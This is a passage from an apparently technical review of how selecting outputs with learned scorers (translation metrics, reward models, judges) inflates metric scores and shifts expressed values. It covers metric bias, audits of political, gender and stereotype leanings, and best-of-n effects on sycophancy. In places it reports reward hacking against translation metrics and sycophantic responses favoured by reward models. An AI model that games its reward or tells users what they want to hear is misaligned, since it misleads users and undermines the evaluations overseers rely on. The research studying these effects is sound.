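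These results concern one metric, one language pair and models that were modest by 2022 standards. Names do seem to affect the scores of newer metrics. *REBEAL* (2026) swapped names in the human references used to score nine translation systems and checked whether each metric still ranked the systems in the same order. The learned metrics xCOMET-XXL and MetricX-24-XXL reversed the order of two or three of the 36 pairs of systems, which would be unlikely if names had no effect on their scores. The character-based metric chrF reversed eight. Part of this gap may be because the two learned metrics also use the source text, where the names were still correct.

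### Better scores without better translations

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether people also judge translations to be better when a metric scores them much higher. They drew 128 samples per source text from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, and selected among them with various metrics. They scored the selected translations automatically for 14 language pairs and had people rate them for six.

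Human raters found no improvement over greedy decoding when MetricX was the utility, even though the average MetricX error score fell from 1.58 to 0.656. MetricX is trained to predict human error scores, so if its scores were accurate, more than half of the weighted errors would have disappeared.

Meanwhile, chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. This metric compares sequences of characters with a human reference, so it penalises unusual wording, whether good or bad. From these scores alone, the translations might have improved while moving away from the reference's wording, as MetricX suggests, or become worse, as chrF suggests. The human ratings support neither conclusion.

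Kovacs and colleagues call the gap between a metric's scores and human ratings *metric bias*. Only one person rated each translation, so differences in strictness between raters add noise, and the study could have missed a small improvement. Selection may also have improved on the base distribution but only matched greedy decoding, since single samples in translation are often worse than the output of greedy decoding or beam search. Such an improvement would matter little to a developer choosing a decoding method, because greedy decoding needs one output instead of 128.

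The contrast with the earlier human evaluations may be related to the strength of the models. A weaker model makes many obvious errors that almost any metric can detect, so selection can remove many of them. A stronger model's candidates differ little in quality, so the metric's own errors have more influence on which one is chosen. This explanation is a conjecture, because none of these studies varies the model's strength while keeping the metric and the raters the same.

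### Why a second metric shares the first one's errors

Researchers who know that selection inflates a metric's scores often evaluate the outputs with a different metric. This works only if the two metrics make unrelated errors. Kovacs and colleagues found that neural metrics make related errors, since they also overestimated translations that other neural metrics had selected.

A small extension of the earlier example with random errors shows the size of the problem. There, picking the best of 16 candidates raised the score by 2.50, half of it true quality and half error. Suppose a second metric, B, has an error of the same size, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ. The average gain on B is then

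1.25 + ρ × 1.25

If the errors are uncorrelated, B shows the true gain of 1.25. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, B shows 1.87, which overestimates the gain by 50% even though nobody used B for selection.

Translation metrics make overlapping errors because most have similar architectures and learn from similar human ratings. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call it *metric interference* when developers use the same or related metrics both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. They ran MBR decoding on 20 candidates from the 7-billion-parameter translation model Tower-v2. The table shows their results for English to Chinese. CometKiwi is a QE metric related to COMET.

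| Decoding | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 | 38.91 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 | 43.45 |

After selection with COMET, CometKiwi and MetricX scores also improve, which looks like independent confirmation, but BLEURT falls slightly and chrF falls by 3.5 points. In the other three translation directions that Pombal and colleagues tested, all the learned metrics, including BLEURT, agreed. A difference of more than one COMET point between two systems normally implies that people prefer the higher-scoring one over 90% of the time. That rule of thumb comes from systems that did not use COMET for selection, so it probably overstates the gain here.

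Pombal and colleagues found that a minority of individual translations caused most of the disagreement. When they compared greedy outputs from a 70-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of translations. Agreement dropped to about 63% when they compared MBR outputs with greedy outputs from the smaller model. In roughly a third of cases, COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Selecting with BLEURT also inflated COMET, but less strongly.

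chrF might undervalue good translations with unusual wording, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison with human scores from the WMT24 competition. For English to Chinese, a Tower system that used COMET to select its translations had higher COMET scores, relative to its human scores, than GPT-4 did. The system ranked first in every language pair on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

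Switching to another metric did not help rank this system correctly. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric's rankings of pairs of systems matched those of human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. COMET scored 0.828, even though the system had used it to select translations. MetricX, xCOMET and CometKiwi all scored about 0.82. When the comparison included only other strong systems, COMET scored 0.68 and the three alternatives about 0.65.

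Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a correction that is trained to predict COMET scores from several other metrics, using translations that no metric selected. For a selected translation, it then estimates the COMET score it would have had without the inflation. The correction raised agreement on strong systems from 0.678 to 0.685 and left it unchanged at 0.828 across all systems. The other metrics' scores are inflated too, which limits how much any such correction can help.

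Judge models have the same weakness. When Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, as the MBR utility for Chinese-to-English translation, its average grade for the translations rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0. The inflation was weaker when they used metrics to select training data instead of final outputs. Small models trained on 80,000 metric-selected translations still tended to score highest on the metric used to select their data, but they also scored higher than a model trained on a random selection on most other metrics.

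### What an ensemble can cancel

If metrics make partly different errors, selecting with several at once should cancel some of those errors. A simple way to do this is to rank the candidates by each metric and keep the one with the best average rank. A translation that ranks first on one metric because of a quirk, but fortieth on the others, then loses to one that ranks third on all of them.

In the human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues, MBR decoding produced better translations with an ensemble of metrics than with a single metric. This is good evidence that part of metric bias is specific to each metric, since an ensemble would not remove an error that all its metrics share.

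By the arithmetic above, choosing the best of 16 candidates with one metric gains 1.25 in true quality. Averaging two metrics with an error correlation of 0.5 raises the gain to 1.34. Averaging more such metrics cannot raise it above 1.44, while a perfect metric would give 1.77. Metrics from different families should therefore be more useful than several closely related ones. The results in *REBEAL* suggest that their errors differ. When the references were in the wrong language, chrF ranked the nine systems almost as before, while the learned metrics changed their rankings. chrF was less reliable than the learned metrics when names were swapped.

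*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry to the 2026 competition, which reranks candidate translations by a round-robin vote that compares them directly with each other. The paper reports that this method agrees with human judgements much better than standard selection with quality metrics does. Better agreement should help, but a scorer that is accurate on average can still misjudge the candidates at the top of the ranking, where the winner is chosen.

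### Overfitting across utility metrics

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested how widely the pattern holds. For English-to-German translation, they drew 256 candidates per sentence from M2M100, a small model with 418 million parameters. They tried five utility metrics for choosing translations and scored every result with six metrics.

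Translations chosen with a given metric as the utility scored highest on that metric. Using COMET as the utility raised COMET by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5, while using BLEURT raised BLEURT by 7.4 and lowered BLEU by 1.4. Two variants of MBR decoding showed the same tendency, one that estimates many of the comparisons instead of computing them and one that weights samples by the model's probabilities.

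*Overfitting* may be too strong a term for some of these results. When COMET was the utility, chrF, BLEURT, BERTScore and CometKiwi scores also rose, with CometKiwi gaining 4.9 points. M2M100 is a weak model by current standards, so much of this improvement may be real. But CometKiwi rose by only 1.2 points when BLEURT was the utility, and CometKiwi's close relationship to COMET may explain part of the difference. Human ratings would be needed to measure that part.

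Soetedjo and colleagues also found that increasing the number of samples used for comparison from 4 to 256 improved scores on nearly all metrics, including those not used for selection. With BLEURT as the utility, BLEU rose from 20.5 to 21.8, still below the 23.2 of the baseline without MBR decoding. They warn that a larger search gives the method more opportunities to exploit a metric's quirks. This is plausible for a larger set of candidates, but their experiment did not test it because they kept the number of candidates at 256.

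Their proposed remedy puts the utilities in a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each sample it is compared with. Singular value decomposition splits this table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The method keeps only the strongest one, two or three, rebuilds the table from them, and picks the candidate with the highest average as usual. The idea is that real agreement between samples produces stronger patterns than the metric's noise does.

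When BLEURT was the utility and one pattern was kept, BLEURT fell by 1.0 point and BLEU rose by 0.6, regaining about 40% of what it had lost. When COMET was the utility and two patterns were kept, no metric changed by more than 0.2 points. The method did not help when BLEU was the utility.

This approach can remove noise that differs from one comparison to the next, but it probably cannot remove the errors that matter most for value shifts. If a metric gives every formal translation a bonus, regardless of which sample the translation is compared with, the bonus appears in every column of the table. This forms a strong pattern, which the method is likely to keep.

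### How far the parallel with reward models goes

Overoptimization and metric bias are the same problem in many respects, and most of the terms correspond:

| Chat answers | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Score from a utility or QE metric |
| Comparisons that train the reward model | Human ratings that train the metric |
| Gold reward model | A second learned metric |
| True reward | Errors marked by human raters |
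| Overoptimization | Metric bias |

Translation metrics and reward models are similar enough to be used in place of each other. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested CometKiwi on the hard part of a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to identify which of two translations people rated higher. CometKiwi is older and much smaller than the two best models on that test, but it roughly matched them on German and beat them on Chinese. Training against a translation metric can also lead to reward hacking, as it can with a reward model. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX scores well, and reports that such scoring errors lead to reward hacking when the metric is used as the reward in reinforcement learning.

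The third row of the table is another reason for caution about the simulated-judge experiments, where the proxy and gold models share errors much as two translation metrics do. In translation, the second metric often showed a gain where human raters found little or none. A gold reward model could likewise overstate the benefits of best-of-n, and its curve could peak later than one based on human ratings.

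The human ratings cannot show where such a peak lies, because Kovacs and colleagues tested only one pool size, 128. True quality may have peaked at a smaller pool size, or it may never have exceeded that of greedy decoding.

The parallel is closest for QE reranking, which scores each candidate on its own, as best-of-n does. MBR decoding instead averages many comparisons for each candidate. We can write the metric's error in a single comparison as b(h) + e(y, h), where b depends only on the candidate h, and e also depends on y, the sample that stands in for the correct answer. If e is random, averaging over 128 samples shrinks its standard deviation by a factor of about 11 but leaves b unchanged. One mistakenly high score can therefore decide the winner under best-of-n but rarely does under MBR decoding, where a candidate has to score well against most of the pool. Averaging does not remove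 consistent errors, such as COMET's low sensitivity to wrong numbers.

Translation also leaves much less freedom of stance than chat does. If a source text opposes a new tax, every competent translation opposes it too, so selecting among translations can hardly change the stance. Some choices remain open, such as politeness, the strength of a loaded word, or a person's gender when the source does not give it. When a user asks a chat model for its view of the tax, the candidates can disagree completely, so a slightly biased scorer can shift the expressed view much more. Chat answers are also harder for people to evaluate. A rater can check a translated opinion against the source, but two raters who disagree about the tax have no source text to settle which answer is better.

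## Audits of the values that scorers favour

Researchers can test a scorer for unintended leanings without sampling from a language model. They write two responses to the same prompt that differ in one value and little else, and record which one the scorer rates higher. Such an *audit* requires few resources and makes it fairly easy to tell what caused a difference in scores. But it leaves out the base distribution, so it can't show how much the difference would change the outputs that a developer keeps.

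### Words of agency and communion

The simplest response to test is a single word. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried 54 versions, half of them about the worst thing. They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists class as *agency* (individual achievement, as in "success" or "capability") and *communion* (relationships, as in "love" or "friends").

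Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect approval and not just familiarity with the words. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. With two bell curves this far apart, a random draw from the higher one exceeds a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

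This difference between the two families of scorers does not mean that Llama-based scorers prefer agency to communion. Their ten highest-scoring words included, on average, 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The Gemma-based scorers had 5 communion words and no agency words in their top ten.

Christian and colleagues found the same split in the language models themselves, before any reward training. Llama 3.2 gave agency words higher ranks than Gemma 2 did, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. To find the words that separate two models most, they gave each word the score

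½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps the result from being dominated by words that neither model would ever write. "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" almost the lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

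They then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With another dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that more data narrowed the gap. They estimate that counteracting the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more.

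That estimate may not hold for other models. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons, and leaned further towards communion than the Gemma-based ones. An existing pair of Llama- and Gemma-based reward models showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a training method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings.

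### Political statements

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) found that three open reward models trained on human preferences all scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. They tested the models on 13,855 pairs of full-sentence statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, matched by topic and kept similar in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is "Police reform is necessary to address systemic racism and excessive use of force", and the right-leaning one calls for giving law enforcement more support and power.

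Fulay and colleagues tested whether training for truthfulness could produce this lean. They trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones, using three sizes of the Pythia language model and four datasets, which covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple everyday facts. Left-leaning statements scored higher than right-leaning ones in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the lean was usually stronger in larger models.

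They tested two possible explanations. One was that the datasets contained political material, but at most about 2% of the examples did, and the lean still appeared after they removed these. The other was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some feature of wording, such as more negations. A simple model that used only sequences of up to three words leaned similarly on the everyday facts, but not on the other three datasets.

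The cause therefore remains uncertain. The results of Christian and colleagues make pretraining a plausible cause, although their study did not test political statements. The paired statements may differ in accuracy as well as in values. A scorer trained on science questions might favour a left-leaning statement about climate change because the statement is more scientifically accurate.

The preference for left-leaning statements also varied by topic. It was strong on climate change, renewable energy and labour unions, but on taxation both groups of reward models scored right-leaning statements higher. The overall average could mislead a developer whose users mostly ask about taxes.

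Newer studies of language models' own answers show how much a measured political lean can depend on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok voted no on 91% of the proposals where "yes" was the progressive answer and on 94% of those where "yes" was the conservative answer. If the test had included only the first kind, this general aversion to change would have looked like conservatism. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that the measured lean of six models can also depend on who seems to be asking.

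### Survey values and style

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) matched 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international poll, with questions that people had put to chatbots. For example, GPT-4o wrote two answers to "Do you consider family important?", one reflecting a high regard for family and the other a lower regard. It then rewrote the answers in 16 styles, each a combination of long or short, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold.

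The audit covered two reward models and four judge models. Without any information about the user, all six favoured secular answers, such as those attaching little importance to God or national pride. They leaned less strongly towards the survey's "self-expression" values, which include putting quality of life above economic and physical security. The scorers differed on abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Most also favoured longer, colder and more difficult answers, though Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred short ones.

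To compare the influence of style and values, Ghate and colleagues gave each scorer a profile of a user's values and preferred style. The scorer then chose between an answer that fitted the user's values but not their style, and one that fitted their style but was further from their values. On average, the scorers chose the answer that fitted the user's style about twice as often, a gap of 33 percentage points. The profile contained about 200 statements on values and four on style, but cutting the value statements to four gave a similar result.

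This experiment shows how scorers use a description of the user, so the balance might be different when they have no profile. A detailed profile was also hard for them to use. The best scorers picked the right answer about 75% of the time with the full profile, compared with over 99% with only the relevant parts.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, seems to contradict the finding of a secular lean. Elle scored the answer options to 493 questions from American opinion polls with seven open reward models, and compared the results with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best. To make the comparison, Elle turned the scores for each question into shares that add up to 1:

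share of option c = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r) over all options

This conversion may explain some of the disagreement. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 become shares of 37%, 33% and 30%, whereas scores of 4, 2 and 0 put 87% on the first option. Best-of-n would select the first option in both cases. But a scorer whose scores are close together will seem closest to groups whose members disagree, whichever option it ranks first.

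### Stereotypes and benchmark scores

StereoSet, an older test for language models, gives a context and three continuations. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", one continuation calls the man a pacifist, another calls him a probable terrorist, and the third is an irrelevant sentence about a dog. Elle found no common pattern among reward models on this test. UltraRM consistently favoured the stereotypes, while several others showed little preference either way.

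Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models and found that averages can hide opposite leanings. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, preferred the anti-stereotypical sentence to the stereotypical one in 49% of all pairs, which looks neutral. The breakdown by topic, converted here from log-odds to percentages, looks very different:

| Topic of the stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical sentence preferred |
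|---|---|---|
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Gender | 242 | 36% |

Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the study, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones. None clearly leaned against either kind of stereotype.

Developers often choose reward models by their scores on RewardBench, which tests chat, reasoning and safety. Among 24 models with published scores, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that higher-scoring models were more accurate on tests of safety, morals and ethics (a rank correlation of 0.80) and stereotyped less by race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was negative (−0.37), though this could be due to chance. The correlations for race and religion largely disappeared when they compared models within the same base-model family. The choice of base model may therefore matter more than benchmark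 performance, which fits the results of Christian and colleagues.

Two tests of gender bias can also give conflicting results. Winogender uses sentences that differ only in the pronoun to describe people in various occupations. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no overall preference between "he" and "she" on this test, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in depth, possibly because a scorer can favour "he" for some occupations and "she" for others, and these preferences cancel out in the average.

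A scorer with a low stereotype rate might also reject relevant answers in best-of-n. InternLM2-7B, for example, scored the irrelevant sentence above the stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, though this fell to 13% when Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text. The same instruction reduced how often the model scored anti-stereotypical sentences above stereotypical ones, from 59% to 45%.

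### Gender in translation metrics

*Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) audited 11 QE metrics on translations from English into languages with grammatical gender. One English sentence describes a person named Tymoshenko as an economist and academic. An Italian translator can use the masculine or feminine form of "academic", or rephrase the sentence to avoid gender. Because the English sentence alone doesn't indicate Tymoshenko's gender, an unbiased metric should score the masculine and feminine translations equally.

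Most of the metrics scored the masculine version of a translation higher than the feminine one in most languages. All except the MetricX models and a judge based on Mistral 7B also scored gender-neutral translations significantly lower than gendered ones. The gaps are small, but they can matter when a developer applies a cut-off. With CometKiwi 23 XXL and a threshold of 0.8, a common way to filter training data, 75% of the masculine Italian translations would pass but only 63% of the feminine ones.

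Zaranis and colleagues also tested sentences with only one correct gender. Sometimes a word in the sentence shows the gender, as in "In her thirties, Tymoshenko has worked as…", and sometimes only the previous sentence does. They counted an error whenever the metric did not score the correct form higher. The table shows the error rate, and its ratio columns show the error rate on feminine sources divided by the rate on masculine ones.

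| Metric | Errors, clue in sentence | Ratio | Errors, clue in previous sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7% | 0.87 | 14% | 2.20 |
| xCOMET XL | 10% | 1.81 | 29% | 4.53 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12% | 1.19 | 22% | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 16% | 1.15 | 44% | 2.64 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 74% | 1.13 | 88% | 1.22 |

CometKiwi 23 XXL made slightly fewer errors on feminine sources when the sentence gave the gender, but in the filtering example it favoured masculine forms when the gender was unknown. A metric can therefore handle stated gender well and still default to masculine forms.

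Mistral 7B looks even-handed mainly because it rarely scored the two forms differently. When the clue was in the previous sentence, it gave both forms the same score in 85% of cases. If a developer breaks such ties at random, the scorer doesn't affect which form is selected.

Most of the metrics were not designed to use a previous sentence, so Zaranis and colleagues placed it in front of both the source and the translation. Translating that previous sentence into the target language first reduced total errors for several metrics, but mainly on masculine sources. For CometKiwi 22, the error rate fell from 28% to 19% while the ratio rose from 0.84 to 6.68. A developer who looked only at total errors would have seen an improvement. The next section covers their experiment in reranking translations with two of the metrics.

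### From a scorer's lean to a value shift

The share of matched pairs in which a scorer prefers a trait does not measure how strong that preference is. Suppose a scorer adds a fixed bonus to answers with some trait, and its scores otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The answers in a matched pair differ only in the trait, so the one with the trait always wins, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1. But if half of single samples show the trait, best-of-16 raises that share to 54% with a bonus of 0.1 and to 86% with a bonus of 1. To predict the shift, researchers need to compare the bonus with the spread of scores among answers sampled for the same prompt.

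Real candidates also differ in several ways at once. A scorer may give slightly higher scores to secular answers and much higher scores to long ones. If the language model's secular answers tend to be short, selection could make them rarer, even though the scorer rates the secular answer higher in every pair that is otherwise matched.

Some scorer biases do not affect selection. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored the same responses under prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. A Skywork reward model scored responses about 0.24 points higher on average when the prompt described a white or male person. Since best-of-n compares only candidates for the same prompt, a constant increase like this cannot change which one is selected.

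Demir and colleagues also found a smaller effect that can change which response is selected. Responses sampled for a prompt about a white person gained 0.33 points when the reward model scored them under that prompt instead of the one about a black person. Responses sampled for the prompt about a black person gained only 0.15 points from the same change of prompt. Half of the difference, about 0.09 points, is a bonus for matching the prompt for which the language model wrote the response. For gender, this bonus was about 0.15 points. The reward model therefore favours content tailored to the person's race or gender, and candidates for the same prompt can differ in how much of this content they contain.

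A scorer's lean also matters only if the base model produces both favoured and unfavoured responses, but Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary, including many that a language model would almost never give as an answer. A language model and a reward model from the same family may share a lean, and the favoured answer could then already be so common that selection would add little.

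With larger pools, a scorer's preference for a value shifts the selected outputs only if it holds among the top-ranked responses, as in the earlier invented example of hedging. Audits often report an average gap in scores, but Shapira and colleagues use such a gap to predict a shift only when optimization is weak. For large pools, the count of agency and communion words in each scorer's top ten is therefore more informative than the average ranks.

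Results for single words also may not apply to full answers. A one-word answer gives the scorer little to judge except the word, whereas a paragraph also varies in accuracy, length and tone. Christian and colleagues point to earlier work that searched for high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens and found similar patterns. This is some evidence that the results extend to longer answers, but a typical chat answer is much longer than nine tokens.

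Most audits test only for biases that researchers thought of in advance. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that starts from the scores instead. It takes 50 pairs of responses, proposes features that might explain why the reward model preferred one response in each pair, and edits the responses to test whether those features change the scores. It keeps the features that pass this test in cases where the reward model disagreed with human annotators. This could reveal unexpected biases, though 50 pairs will miss rare ones.

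There is some evidence that an audit can predict how well a scorer will select responses. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers could pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four, for ten cultures. Questions about values were the hardest. The researchers then used 20 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on three other tests of cultural knowledge. Reward models that did well in the audit tended to select better responses, while a general benchmark translated into many languages hardly predicted the results. But they measured the quality of the selected responses, not how often those responses expressed a particular value.

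## Measurements of what selected outputs say

An audit predicts a value shift from the scores of prepared responses. To measure the shift directly, researchers have to sample responses from a model, apply the selector, and label what the selected responses say.

### Estimating the shift from one pool

The obvious method is to run best-of-n many times and label each selected output, but with n = 16 this takes sixteen samples per label. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes a more efficient method that estimates best-of-n results from ordinary samples.

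Suppose a researcher draws M samples for one prompt, scores them all, and labels each one for the trait. Any n of these samples form a pool that best-of-n could have faced, and the researcher can average over every such pool without running any of them. The i-th lowest-scoring sample wins a pool when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it. Its share of the wins is therefore

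weight of the i-th lowest = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

The estimated trait rate under best-of-n is the sum of the weights of the samples that show the trait. The value shift is this rate minus the unweighted share of samples that show the trait.

With four samples and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring sample is selected from none of them, the next from one, the next from two and the highest from three. The table gives the weights for every n, along with the estimated rate when only the second-highest sample shows the trait.

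| Sample | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second lowest | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second highest (shows the trait) | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Highest score | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated trait rate | 25% | 33% | 25% | 0% |

One set of labels therefore gives a whole curve, including any rise and fall. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that these weights give an unbiased estimate of the highest reward among n samples. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* proves that the estimate is also unbiased for any function of the selected response, including a yes-or-no trait label.

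If the two highest-scoring samples tie at n = 2, each should get the average of their weights, 5/12, which has the same effect as breaking the tie at random. Shah and Li (2026) warn in *Holdout Best-of-N* that sorting software may otherwise favour whichever tied sample comes first in the file.

The estimate also gets noisier as n approaches M, because a few top samples receive most of the weight. With 64 samples, an estimate for n = 4 is about as precise as one from 27 independently selected outputs, while an estimate for n = 16 is only about as precise as one from 7. Researchers compensate by averaging over many prompts. Shah and Li stress that the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between prompts, since candidates from one pool are not independent repetitions.

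If the researcher ranks the samples by the same trait labels instead of by score, the formula gives the highest trait rate that any selector could reach with best-of-n on those samples. When the real scorer barely changes the trait rate, comparing its rate with this maximum shows whether the scorer only weakly favors the trait or the samples varied too little for selection to change the rate much.

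### A separate judge for the trait

The labels used to measure a trait in selected outputs have to come from something other than the selector. Suppose a judge model picks one of eight answers at random from those it does not flag as flattering. Half of all samples flatter the user, and the judge misses one in five of these but never flags an honest answer. It passes the 50% of samples that are honest and another 10% that are flattering, so about 17% of the selected answers flatter the user. If the same judge labels the selected answers, it will flag fewer than one in a thousand, because selection has already removed nearly every answer it would flag.

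Random errors cause a similar problem, because selection favours candidates whose scores are too high by luck. Shah and Li propose a method for judges whose scores vary between readings. The researcher collects K scores for each candidate, uses all but one to pick a winner, and evaluates the winner with the score left out, repeating this until each score has been left out once. They prove that no calculation from the same K scores can give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all K, but one new score for the winner is enough to give one.

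Rescoring an output with the same judge removes only random error. Catching the judge's consistent mistakes requires human labels or a second judge that makes different mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generation, uses one set of scores to pick an image and separate verdicts to determine whether that image is correct.

### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, for example by agreeing with a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested how selection affects it, using the reward model that had helped train Anthropic's Claude 2. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, then used the reward model to select one response from 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 32.

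They measured three kinds of sycophancy:

- *Feedback sycophancy* is how much more positive the comments on an argument become when the user claims to like it rather than dislike it. GPT-4 judged how positive the comments were.
- *Answer sycophancy* is the change in accuracy when the user hints at an answer.
- *Mimicry sycophancy* is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without naming the real poet. A text search detected this.

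None of these measures used the reward model's own scores. The first two also compare versions of the same prompt, so a selector that favors cheerful comments counts as sycophantic only if it favors them more when the user wants them.

Best-of-n with the Claude 2 reward model lowered answer and mimicry sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues then repeated the selection with the same reward model, but began each conversation it scored with a short exchange in which the user asked for honesty and the assistant agreed. This version consistently selected less sycophantic responses than the standard one. Selection with the standard reward model therefore missed some honest responses in the pool, even on tasks where it reduced sycophancy overall.

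One likely reason for the mixed result is that agreement is only one of many features that affect a response's score. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset that was part of this reward model's training data. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance. If a scorer ranked an agreeing response above a disagreeing one 56% of the time, and half of all samples agreed, best-of-2 would raise agreement only from 50% to 53%.

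Feedback and mimicry sycophancy both rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, although mimicry fell under best-of-n sampling with the same reward model. The training used a different mix of prompts and changed the model's weights, and either might explain the difference. In a separate training run with another reward model and a 52-billion-parameter language model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend.

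### Searching 4,096 samples for a correction

Sharma and colleagues also tested selection on a model that they had told to mislead people. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as "all rocks are solid", and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by how plausible Claude 2 found them. They asked the helpful-only model for 4,096 persuasive paragraphs supporting each misconception, but some of the paragraphs refuted it instead. They then tested whether a reward model would select these refutations.

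"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared the Claude 2 reward model with an ideal scorer that always ranks a refutation above any other response. For the hardest misconceptions, the response selected by the Claude 2 reward model failed to refute the false belief in about 75% of cases, compared with about 25% for the ideal scorer.

The ideal scorer can fail only when none of the 4,096 samples refutes the misconception. The pools for about three-quarters of these misconceptions therefore held at least one refutation, but the Claude 2 reward model selected one for only about a third of them. Selection still made responses more truthful than single samples from this model. The hardest level has only about 33 misconceptions, so each percentage could be off by about 15 points. Claude 2 judged whether each response refuted the misconception, but it was told to ignore whether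 the claim was true, which should limit any bias it shares with the reward model.

Another comparison from the same experiment suggests why the reward model missed so many refutations. It ranked a persuasive false paragraph above a bare denial, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model ranked the false paragraph higher only 45% of the time, even for the hardest misconceptions. A model instructed to deceive may write brief or half-hearted refutations, which the reward model would then rank below a fluent falsehood.

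The experiment is a stress test, and ordinary assistants produce corrections far more often. The language models and the reward model are also more than three years old. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but comparing against an ideal scorer on the same samples is still a useful method.

### Predicting the direction prompt by prompt

More recently, Shapira and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference for supporting or correcting the user on a given prompt predicts how selection shifts the responses to that prompt. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user ("I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure") or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses instructed to support the user and 64 instructed to correct the user. Three open reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion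 parameters, scored all the responses.

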